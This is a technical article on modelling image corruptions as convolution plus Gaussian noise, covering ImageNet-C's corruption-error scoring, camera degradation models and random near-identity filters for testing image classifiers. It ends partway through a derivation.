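# Noise and convolution as models of image corruption, and what they show about the robustness of image classifiers

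## Image corruptions and how robustness to them is scored

An image corruption is a change that lowers an image's quality without changing its correct label. Examples include blur, sensor noise, fog and heavy compression. An out-of-focus camera in poor light produces both blur and noise, because the lens spreads each point of the scene over its surroundings and the sensor adds a random error to every pixel. Both have simple mathematical models, convolution for the blur and added Gaussian noise for the sensor error. A researcher can apply these two operations to any photograph and check whether an image classifier still labels it correctly.

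An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. For ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, the list has 1,000 labels. The classifiers here are neural networks, trained by adjusting their parameters until they label the training images well. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on new images, which is the probability $P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$ that $f$ returns the correct label $y$ when the image and label are drawn from the same distribution $D$ as the training data.

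That figure can mislead once the images change. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes shifts in the images themselves (covariate shift), in how often each label occurs (label shift) and in which label goes with which image (concept shift). Corruptions are covariate shifts. The survey also gives the example of a change of hospital, where a model trained on one hospital's scans may fail on scans from another hospital's equipment, although doctors read them without trouble.

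### Average case, worst case and natural change

The standard definition of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let $C$ be a set of corruption functions, each of which turns an image $x$ into a corrupted image $c(x)$, with probabilities that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. The corruption robustness of $f$ is then

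$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over corruptions. Suppose a camera's bad pictures are noisy three times out of four and blurred otherwise, and a classifier gets 60% of the noisy ones right and 40% of the blurred ones. Its corruption robustness is 55%. Swap the two frequencies and the same classifier has 45%. The number depends on $C$ as well as on $f$, and the right frequencies for a given use are hard to know. The benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built gives every corruption the same weight.

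Adversarial robustness is a worst-case quantity. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $v$ that someone has computed in order to fool a particular classifier, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write robustness to it as

$$\min_{\|v\|_p<b}P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+v)=y\big),$$

where $b$ is a small limit on the size of $v$. (In practice an attacker usually computes a new $v$ for each image.) The gap between a random change and a computed one is enormous. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured both on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Attacks with a length of about 0.12, taking length as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%. Gaussian noise had to reach a length of 39.0, some 300 times as much, before the network misclassified half of the images.

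Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, does not reliably improve accuracy on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 39.2% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, while an adversarially trained one reached 29.1%. For the larger ResNet-152, accuracy in fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%, although the adversarially trained version also had an added denoising layer. Earlier studies on smaller datasets had reported gains from adversarial training, so it is safest to measure robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions separately.

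A natural distribution shift comes from how people collected the images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Its natural examples include ImageNetV2, which a later team collected by repeating the process behind the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Synthetic shifts are much easier to work with because every corrupted image has a clean original, so a researcher can trace a changed prediction to the corruption and vary the corruption's strength. Researchers can't do this with ImageNetV2, because no known function produces it from the original test set.

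People want classifiers that work on ordinary photographs, most of which have not been corrupted by a program. Across 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found at most a weak connection between accuracy on images corrupted by a program and accuracy on images that changed for other reasons. To interpret that finding, readers need to know what the synthetic tests do to an image and how researchers turn the results into a score.

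### Convolution and Gaussian noise in numbers

A grey image is a grid of numbers, here from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image is three such grids. A convolution replaces each pixel by a weighted sum of its neighbours, itself included. The small grid of weights is the kernel, also called a filter. Take this kernel $k$ and a patch of an image with a vertical edge in it:

$$k=\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
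\text{patch}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.8\\0.2&0.2&0.8\\0.2&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights in the kernel's left, middle and right columns add up to 4/16, 8/16 and 4/16. The new value of the central pixel is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the dark area continues to the left and the bright area to the right, the same sum lowers the first bright pixel from 0.8 to 0.65. A row of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 becomes 0.2, 0.35, 0.65, 0.8, so the kernel has blurred the sharp edge into a ramp. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise describe Gaussian blur as a weighted average in which farther pixels count for less. Because the weights add up to 1, an evenly grey area keeps its brightness.

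The identity kernel, written $\delta$, has weight 1 at the centre and 0 everywhere else, so it leaves every image unchanged. In the patch above, for example, the central pixel stays at 0.2. A kernel whose weights differ only slightly from those of $\delta$ changes an image only slightly.

To add Gaussian noise to an image, a program draws a separate random number for each pixel from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma$ and adds the product to the pixel. If three neighbouring pixels all have the value 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.08 and the draws are 0.6, −1.3 and 0.2, the pixels become 0.548, 0.396 and 0.516. About two thirds of all pixels change by less than $\sigma$. The benchmark described next uses five strengths, which Rusak and colleagues list as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. At 0.38, a mid-grey pixel has nearly a one-in-five chance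 of ending up below 0 or above 1, in which case the program clips it to 0 or 1.

Convolution with a fixed kernel gives the same result each time it is applied to the same image. It can smear an edge but cannot add specks to a blank wall. Noise is random, so its result differs each time, and it makes the wall look grainy without moving the edge.

### The design and rules of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the validation images of ImageNet. The resulting 75 corrupted copies of the validation set are ImageNet-C. The corruptions fall into four groups:

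- Noise: Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, scattered wrong pixels of the sort that bit errors cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion of the camera, and zoom, which occurs when the camera moves rapidly towards an object.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens or window, fog, and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (a stretching or squeezing of small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

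Some of these corruptions are convolutions or additive noise, and others are neither. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied corruptions from image to image where they could, for example by giving each photograph its own fog cloud.

They describe the severities as running "from negligible to pulverizing", and at the upper end it is less certain that the correct label still applies. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves out severity 5 because the degradation often hides the object. If a person could no longer name the object, a classifier's wrong answer is weak evidence that the classifier is flawed.

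ImageNet-C is for testing only. Researchers may train a network on ImageNet and any other images, but they should keep the benchmark's corruptions out of training, since it is meant to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the draft of the paper, prohibited training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages such training and requires researchers to state clearly whether they did it. It permits training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supplies four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

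This rule still allows training on corruptions very similar to some of those in the test. Speckle noise, for example, is one of the four extras and not one of the 15 test corruptions. When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, its accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 29% to 55%, while its accuracy in fog stayed at 46%. Uneven gains like these are a reason to look at the score for each corruption separately.

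### From error rates to corruption error

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, that is, the share of images for which its single best guess is wrong. Averaging these raw errors would let the hard corruptions dominate, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, on the same images:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

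This ratio, usually given as a percentage, is the corruption error. Its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

On Gaussian noise, for example, Rusak and colleagues report that ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 29.3% over the five severities, so its raw error is 70.7%. AlexNet's average error is 88.6%. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 70.7 / 88.6 = 79.8%, which rounds to the published score of 80. The table repeats the calculation for all 15 corruptions, using AlexNet's errors from Hendrycks and Dietterich and ResNet-50's accuracies from Rusak and colleagues.

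| Group | Corruption | AlexNet raw error (%) | ResNet-50 raw error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 70.7 | 80 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 73.0 | 82 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 76.2 | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 61.3 | 75 |
| Blur | Glass | 82.6 | 73.2 | 89 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 61.3 | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 63.8 | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 67.5 | 78 |
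| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 61.9 | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 54.2 | 66 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 32.0 | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 60.9 | 71 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6 | 54.8 | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelate | 71.8 | 55.2 | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG | 60.7 | 46.6 | 77 |
| | Average | 78.9 | 60.8 | 76.7 (mCE) |

Raw error and corruption error can rank the same results in opposite orders. ResNet-50 misclassifies more images under Gaussian noise than under elastic transformation (70.7% against 54.8%), but its corruption error is lower for the noise (80 against 85) because AlexNet does so badly on noise. Corruption error can also exceed 100, because it is not a share of images. SqueezeNet, a very small network, scores 134 on JPEG compression, which corresponds to a raw error of about 81%.

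Recent papers use both scales, and mixing them across papers leads to worse mistakes. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports ImageNet-C results as plain accuracy, with an average of 25.7% for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. That is a raw error of 74.3%, which looks slightly better than ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 but much worse than its raw error of 60.8%. Even the comparison of raw errors is valid only if both averages cover the same severities.

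Two mCE scores may not be comparable either. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline could replace AlexNet, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses a different one, along with 49 corruptions and mostly three severities. Its best score on one set of questions about images, 62.9%, is a percentage of that baseline's error rather than AlexNet's. Training details also affect the score. Hendrycks (2021) reports an mCE of 80.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase, about four points worse than the 76.7 above, so a small difference between two papers may have little to do with the method being tested.

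Scores on ImageNet-C have improved a great deal since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for its own network and 24.1 for that network's predecessor, where lower is better. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, think such scores are close to saturation and doubt that they still measure performance on unfamiliar images, because training sets gathered from the web already contain blur and JPEG artefacts.

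An mCE also mixes two things: how good a classifier is on clean images and how much it loses on corrupted ones. To isolate the loss, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error first. Their printed formula lacks a pair of brackets, which Wang and colleagues supply:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

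The relative mCE is the average of these relative scores over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, so for Gaussian noise the relative score is (70.7 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 1.04. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but its error rises slightly more when the noise is added. Over all 15 corruptions its relative mCE is 105.0, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". Some other designs did better. DenseNet-121, for example, has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

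The relative score has its own weakness because its denominator can be small. AlexNet loses only 17.2 points to JPEG compression, compared with 45.1 to Gaussian noise, so losing a few more points on JPEG images changes the ratio a lot. SqueezeNet's relative score on JPEG is 229, which accounts for nearly half of the amount by which its relative mCE of 117.9 exceeds AlexNet's 100.

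## Writing a corruption as a convolution followed by noise

Blur and sensor noise fit into a single equation. Let $x$ be a clean image, $k$ a kernel whose weights add up to 1, $n$ standard Gaussian noise with one draw per pixel value, and $\sigma$ its strength. The corrupted image is

$$y=\mathrm{clip}(k*x+\sigma n),$$

where $*$ stands for convolution and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. This is the convolution-plus-noise model. Setting $\sigma=0$ leaves a pure blur, and setting $k=\delta$ leaves pure Gaussian noise.

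### From the camera to the equation

The pattern that a single bright point of the scene leaves on the sensor is the point spread function, or PSF. Because these patterns overlap, each pixel collects light from several neighbouring points. If the pattern is the same everywhere in the picture, the total at pixel $i$ is a convolution with the PSF as its kernel:

$$(k*x)_i=\sum_j k_j\,x_{i-j}.$$

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, describe the shapes this kernel takes. For defocus, it is an image of the lens opening, typically a disk, whose size depends on how far the object is from the plane in focus. For motion, it is the path the object or the shaking camera traces while the shutter is open. They scale each kernel so that its values add up to 1.

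The sensor then counts photons. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of the same grey wall differ slightly, and the electronics add an error of their own when they read out the count. Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017), in *Dirty Pixels*, write both steps, for each colour channel, as

$$y=\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{Poisson}(k*x/\alpha)+\sigma_r n\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the brightness that one photon contributes and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the read-out error. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a pixel with blurred brightness $m$ has noise with variance $\alpha m+\sigma_r^2$. The convolution-plus-noise model replaces this expression with a constant $\sigma^2$. The blur comes before the noise in both equations because light passes through the lens before it reaches the sensor.

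### Where the equation departs from a real camera

A single kernel rarely describes the blur in a whole photograph. A face in focus in front of a distant street needs at least two kernels, and the face blocks some of the light from the street along its outline. In *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, Lee, Kim and Cho (2026) compute PSFs that change with the lens, the distance of the object and its position in the frame. Their program sorts the scene into depth layers, blurs each with its own PSF and combines the layers so that near objects cover far ones. They began with 1,281 published lens designs and kept 700. They report that the disks and Gaussian kernels used in earlier work do not reproduce the characteristics of individual lenses. Vasiljevic and colleagues knew that real blur varies across an image but chose uniform kernels because these are easier to analyse.

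A noise model with the same $\sigma$ at every brightness is also wrong for raw sensor data. If $\alpha=0.01$ and $\sigma_r=0.02$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.037 where the brightness is 0.1 and 0.097 where it is 0.9.

Image files complicate this because their pixel values are not proportional to light. Before saving a picture, a camera applies gamma correction, which raises each brightness to a power of roughly 1/2.2. A real blur happens before this correction, so it spreads bright areas further into dark ones than a blur computed on stored values does. In the earlier example of a vertical edge, convolution raised the last dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.35. If 0.2 and 0.8 are stored values, applying the same kernel to the light and then applying gamma correction gives about 0.45.

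For the noise, on the other hand, gamma correction helps. Anger, Delbracio and Facciolo (2018), in *Modeling Realistic Degradations in Non-blind Deconvolution*, point out that it roughly evens out photon noise. The reason is easiest to see with a power of 1/2. Photon noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha m}$, and the curve $\sqrt m$ has slope $1/(2\sqrt m)$. After the correction the noise therefore has a standard deviation of about

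$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha m}}{2\sqrt m}=\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{2},$$

whatever the brightness. The argument fails in deep shadow, where the slope is steep enough to magnify the read-out error. Elsewhere, a constant $\sigma$ is a better approximation for stored values than for raw ones. A careful program could thus undo the gamma correction, convolve, redo the correction and only then add Gaussian noise.

Very bright objects cause a different error. Suppose a lamp has brightness 5, the sensor can record at most 1, and everything around the lamp is black. A real blur with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 produces 0.5, 4 and 0.5, which the sensor clips to 0.5, 1 and 0.5. In a sharp photograph, the lamp is already clipped to 1, so a program that applies the same blur to the photograph produces 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The synthetic blur therefore dims a lamp that should stay white and makes its halo too faint.

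Anger and colleagues call convolution plus noise "over-simplistic" for such reasons. Their fuller version is

$$y=Q\Big(\min(c,\;k*x+n)^{1/\gamma}\Big),$$

where $n$ is the noise at its full strength, $c$ is the sensor's limit, $\gamma$ sets the gamma correction and $Q$ rounds to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

Even this leaves out most of what happens inside a camera. A typical sensor records one colour per pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which mixes their noise. It also adjusts the colours and usually compresses the file. Such later processing can affect classifier tests. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions in memory instead of using the benchmark's compressed files, and their ResNet-50 reached 44.9% accuracy on Gaussian noise. Rusak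 and colleagues reported 29.3% for a ResNet-50. The networks and software also differed, so compression may not explain the whole gap, but a test report should state whether the images were compressed after they were corrupted.

Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, measured how much several of these simplifications worsen deblurring. They convolved sharp video frames with random kernels, added further steps of the camera process one at a time, and trained a deblurring network on each version. They then tested the networks on real blurred photographs taken with a Sony camera, from the RealBlur collection, and with an industrial camera, from the BSD collection. The scores are in decibels (dB), and a rise of 3 dB means the squared error of the restored image has halved.

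| Training images | Score on RealBlur (dB) | Score on BSD (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution of stored values | 29.09 | 29.22 |
| Convolution of values proportional to light | 29.28 | 29.72 |
| The same, plus Gaussian noise | 29.50 | 30.22 |
| The same, plus clipped highlights | 30.40 | 30.31 |
| As above, with Poisson and Gaussian noise and the Sony camera's processing | 30.75 | 29.72 |
| Real blurred photographs from the same collection | 30.79 | 33.35 |

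On the Sony photographs, training on the full simulation works nearly as well as training on real data, and simulating clipped highlights helps more than any other single step. On BSD, simulating the Sony camera gives worse results than adding simple Gaussian noise, so a realistic simulation has to match the particular camera. These results are for deblurring networks, and a classifier may be more or less sensitive to the same details.

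### The classical degradation model and its extensions

Researchers who restore images have used the same equation for decades, usually with extra steps. In super-resolution, the task is to reconstruct a large, sharp image from a small, poor one. Pairs of such images are hard to photograph, so researchers make the poor image from the sharp one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Practical Degradation Model for Deep Blind Image Super-Resolution*, give the traditional recipe as convolution, downsampling (a reduction in the number of pixels) and white Gaussian noise. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Real-ESRGAN*, add JPEG compression and call the result the classical degradation model:

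$$y=\big[(k*x)\downarrow_r+\,n\big]_{\mathrm{JPEG}},$$

where $\downarrow_r$ shrinks the image by a factor $r$. Without the shrinking and the compression, this is the convolution-plus-noise model before clipping.

Many methods have used only part of the formula. According to *A Closer Look at Blind Super-Resolution* (2022), they typically vary the blur, keep the noise at one level and leave out compression. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2025) still uses the formula, with circular Gaussian blur and additive Gaussian noise.

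Wang, Xie and colleagues found that a network trained on classically degraded images could restore some real photographs but amplified the noise in others. They think this is because pictures from the internet have often been degraded more than once. For example, someone takes a photograph with a phone, sharpens and resizes it, and uploads it to a service that compresses it again. *Real-ESRGAN* therefore applies the whole sequence of degradations twice with different random settings. Each round uses Gaussian noise half the time and Poisson noise the other half, and most images also receive a filter that imitates the false outlines left by sharpening. Zhang and colleagues instead shuffle the order of the steps, because the supposedly sharp image may itself be blurred or noisy.

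More elaborate kernels seem to matter less than these additions. When Wang, Xie and colleagues removed the non-Gaussian blur shapes but kept the sharpening filter, most restored images hardly changed. They also say that their longer recipe does not cover all real degradations, and that the network can make unfamiliar ones worse.

Two rounds of blur, resizing, noise and compression, all with random settings, give training data useful variety, and training doesn't require knowing which step degraded which image. But a researcher testing a classifier wants to know what caused a loss of accuracy, which is hard to determine after so many random steps. The two-step model is less realistic, but it makes test results much easier to interpret.

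### Blending the identity with a blur

To study weak corruptions, a researcher needs kernels that start at no change and grow stronger by degrees. A simple family mixes the identity kernel with a chosen blur $b$:

$$k=(1-t)\,\delta+t\,b,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The image is unchanged at $t=0$ and fully blurred at $t=1$. Because convolution is linear, $k*x=(1-t)x+t(b*x)$, so a program can blur the image once and then mix the sharp and blurred versions in any proportion. If the weights of $b$ add up to 1, so do those of $k$.

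*Blur, Noise, and Compression Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kaneko and Harada, 2020) uses a related mixture in an image generator that learns from degraded pictures. It gives every kernel entry its own mixing weight between 0 and 1. This is more flexible than a single $t$, but unequal weights can produce a kernel that doesn't sum to 1, which changes the brightness of the image. A single $t$ keeps the sum at 1.

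The blend controls the strength of the blur but doesn't model a lens going out of focus. With a wide blur $b$ and a small $t$, it adds a faint, broad haze to a sharp image, whereas slight defocus spreads every point over a small disk. Changing the width of the kernel comes closer to defocus. Zhang and colleagues do this with Gaussian kernels, the narrowest of which has a width of 0.1 pixels and is effectively the identity.

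For example, let $b=(1/3,1/3,1/3)$ and $t=0.3$ for a single row of pixels. The outer weights of $k$ are 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 and the central weight is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, so $k=(0.1,0.8,0.1)$.

What this does to an image depends on how fine the detail is. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves, from very slow changes in brightness up to the fastest possible pattern, which alternates from one pixel to the next. A symmetric kernel such as this one only multiplies the height of each wave by a factor, and the list of these factors is the kernel's frequency response. For the example it is

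$$K(\omega)=0.8+0.2\cos\omega,$$

where $\omega$ runs from 0 for an even grey to $\pi$ for alternating pixels. An even grey keeps its value, because $K(0)=1$. At the highest frequency, $K(\pi)=0.6$. To check this, take the stripes 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, which lie 0.1 above and below mid-grey. A bright stripe becomes 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.56, which is 0.06 above mid-grey.

If $B$ is the frequency response of $b$, the blend has the response $1-t+tB(\omega)$. For the three-pixel average, $B(\pi)=-1/3$, so the finest stripes fade as $t$ grows and vanish at $t=0.75$, where the kernel is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Beyond that they return weakly, with light and dark exchanged, so $t$ can't be read as a percentage of blur.

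### Adding the noise before or after the blur

Suppose a program adds the noise first and then blurs. Since convolution is linear,

$$k*(x+\sigma n)=k*x+\sigma\,(k*n).$$

Noise added after the blur is white, meaning that it has the same average power at every frequency and that errors at neighbouring pixels are unrelated. If the noise is added before the blur, the picture is blurred in the same way, but the kernel also filters the noise, so its average power varies with frequency and errors at neighbouring pixels become correlated.

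With the kernel (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the noise at pixel $i$ becomes $\sigma(0.1n_{i-1}+0.8n_i+0.1n_{i+1})$. The three draws are independent, so the variance is $\sigma^2(0.01+0.64+0.01)=0.66\,\sigma^2$. The next pixel shares two of the three draws, which gives a covariance of $\sigma^2(0.8\times0.1+0.1\times0.8)=0.16\,\sigma^2$ and a correlation of 0.16 / 0.66, or about 0.24. The grain is weaker and slightly coarser than before. Other points on the same blend give these values:

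| $t$ | Kernel | Response at the highest frequency | Share of noise variance kept | Correlation of neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.3 | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.6 | 66% | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1/3 | 33.3% | 0.67 |

For any kernel, the power of the filtered noise at frequency $\omega$ is

$$S(\omega)=\sigma^2\,|K(\omega)|^2,$$

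because the filter multiplies the height of each wave by $K(\omega)$ and power is proportional to the square of the height. In the example it falls from $\sigma^2$ for the slowest waves to $0.36\,\sigma^2$ for the fastest. A researcher could raise $\sigma$ by 23% to restore the lost variance, but the power would still be uneven, with about 1.5 times $\sigma^2$ at the slow end and 0.55 times $\sigma^2$ at the fast end.

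Filtered noise is common in real data, and its effects can go unnoticed. In many deblurring datasets, the blurred images are averages of sharp video frames, and averaging removes much of the frames' noise. When Rim and colleagues inserted computed frames to make the motion smoother, their network's score on real photographs fell from 30.90 to 30.20 dB. When they also added Gaussian noise after averaging, the network scored slightly higher with the inserted frames (31.77 dB) than without them (31.69 dB). The harm from training on overly clean images had hidden the benefit of smoother motion.

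### The size of the change and its effect on a classifier

A natural way to compare a blur with noise is to measure how far each moves the image. Before clipping, the change is $(k-\delta)*x+\sigma n$. Squaring it and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|k*x+\sigma n-x\|^2=\|(k-\delta)*x\|^2+2\sigma\,\mathbb E\langle (k-\delta)*x,\,n\rangle+\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\|n\|^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on the image. Each of the $N$ pixel values contributes 1 to the average of $\|n\|^2$. What remains is

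$$\|(k-\delta)*x\|^2+N\sigma^2,$$

one part from the blur and one from the noise. Clipping can only make the total smaller, since every clean value already lies between 0 and 1. It also biases the noise: a black pixel under noise of strength 0.38 can only become brighter, by about 0.15 on average.

The noise part has about the same length for every image of a given size. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.1$ moves it by a length of about 39 before clipping. That matches the length at which Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 misclassified half of the images.

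The blur part depends on the picture. For the blend it equals $t^2\|(b-\delta)*x\|^2$, so doubling $t$ quadruples it, and on a blank wall it is zero for every $t$. At an edge between pixels of 0.2 and pixels of 0.8, the kernel (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) changes the two pixels next to the edge to 0.26 and 0.74 and leaves the others the same, for a total squared change of 0.0072. Noise has the same expected squared change with $\sigma=0.042$ in a row of four pixels, but with $\sigma=0.0085$ in a row of 100 pixels with one such edge. Matching a blur and a noise by size therefore requires a different $\sigma$ for each image, or an average over many images.

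Two corruptions of the same size may not be equally harmful, because the total doesn't measure where the change falls. The blur only lowers the contrast at the edge, while the noise alters every pixel a little. Their effects also vary with frequency. Photographs have most of their power in slow changes of brightness, so white noise is strongest relative to the picture in fine detail, which is also where blur removes the largest share of the signal.

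Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew Gaussian noise, filtered it to keep only slow or only fast waves, and rescaled it so that every version had the same length. For the slowest waves, an ordinarily trained network made less than half as many errors as either a network trained on noisy images or one trained on adversarial images. For fast waves, it did far worse than the other two. No one could have predicted either result from the size of the noise alone.

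The frequencies a classifier is sensitive to also depend on its training data. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) added waves of a fixed strength to the images given to classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both classifiers were sensitive to low-frequency waves, but only the CIFAR-10 classifier was also sensitive to high-frequency ones.

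Matching the size at every frequency is a stricter comparison, but Yin and colleagues found a case where it also fails, so frequency content isn't all that matters. They trained a network on random noise whose typical strength at each frequency equalled that of the fog corruption. The network's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest.

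## Drawing random filters close to the identity

Blending the identity kernel with a blur requires choosing the blur, and a network that copes with that blur may still fail on others. A researcher may therefore prefer to draw the kernel at random, close enough to $\delta$ that the picture stays recognisable. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) does this as part of data augmentation, in which a network learns from altered copies of its training images. It alters them with random filters, warps and colour changes.

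### The random filter

PRIME's filter turns an image $x$ into

$$x*(\delta+\omega'),$$

where $\omega'$ is a grid of $K\times K$ independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_\omega$. Here $K$ is the width of the kernel in pixels, and $\omega'$ is a kernel, not a frequency. At $\sigma_\omega=0$ the image stays as it is.

For a single row of pixels and $\sigma_\omega=0.05$, the draws 0.03, −0.06 and 0.04 give the kernel (0.03, 0.94, 0.04), a weak blur that reduces the amplitude of the finest stripes to 87%. The draws −0.05, 0.02 and −0.04 give (−0.05, 1.02, −0.04), which sharpens the image by raising that amplitude by 11%, but also darkens an even grey by 7%. A lens cannot sharpen in this way, because it spreads light with weights that are never negative. The weights on the two sides of the centre usually differ, so the filter also shifts fine detail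 slightly sideways.

### Why the entries are Gaussian

Modas and colleagues wanted the filters to be as varied as possible for a given size and strength. Their measure of variety is entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They define the strength as the expected squared change to the image, $\mathbb E\|\omega'*x\|_2^2$. Since this depends on the image, they bound it with Young's inequality:

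$$\mathbb E\|\omega'*x\|_2^2\le\|x\|_1^2\;\mathbb E\|\omega'\|_2^2,$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the pixel values. They then fix the part that belongs to the filter, $\mathbb E\|\omega'\|_2^2=K^2\sigma_\omega^2$, and look for the distribution with the highest entropy.

They find it with the equipartition theorem of statistical physics, but a short argument gives the same answer. Let $v_j$ be the mean square of entry $j$, so that the $v_j$ add up to $K^2\sigma_\omega^2$, and let $h$ be the entropy. Then

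$$h(\omega')\;\le\;\sum_j h(\omega'_j)\;\le\;\sum_j\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,v_j)\;\le\;\frac{K^2}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_\omega^2).$$

The entropy reaches the final value only if the entries are independent, Gaussian with mean 0, and equal in variance, which is how PRIME draws them.

However, the answer depends on the constraints. If the kernel's weights also had to be non-negative and add up to 1, as in a camera blur, a uniform draw from all such kernels would have the highest entropy. The argument therefore justifies Gaussian entries for someone who wants variety at a given filter strength, but it gives no reason to think that real corruptions look like these filters.

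### The expected size of the change

Young's inequality is very loose here. For an evenly grey image of 224 × 224 pixels, $\|x\|_1^2$ is 50,176 times $\|x\|_2^2$. An exact value is available if the image wraps around at its borders, so that the pixel beyond the right edge is the one at the left edge. Let $S_jx$ be the image shifted to position $j$ of the kernel. Then $\omega'*x=\sum_j\omega'_jS_jx$, and

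$$\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_j\omega'_jS_jx\Big\|^2=\sum_{j,l}\mathbb E[\omega'_j\omega'_l]\,\langle S_jx,S_lx\rangle=\sigma_\omega^2\sum_j\|S_jx\|^2=K^2\sigma_\omega^2\|x\|^2.$$

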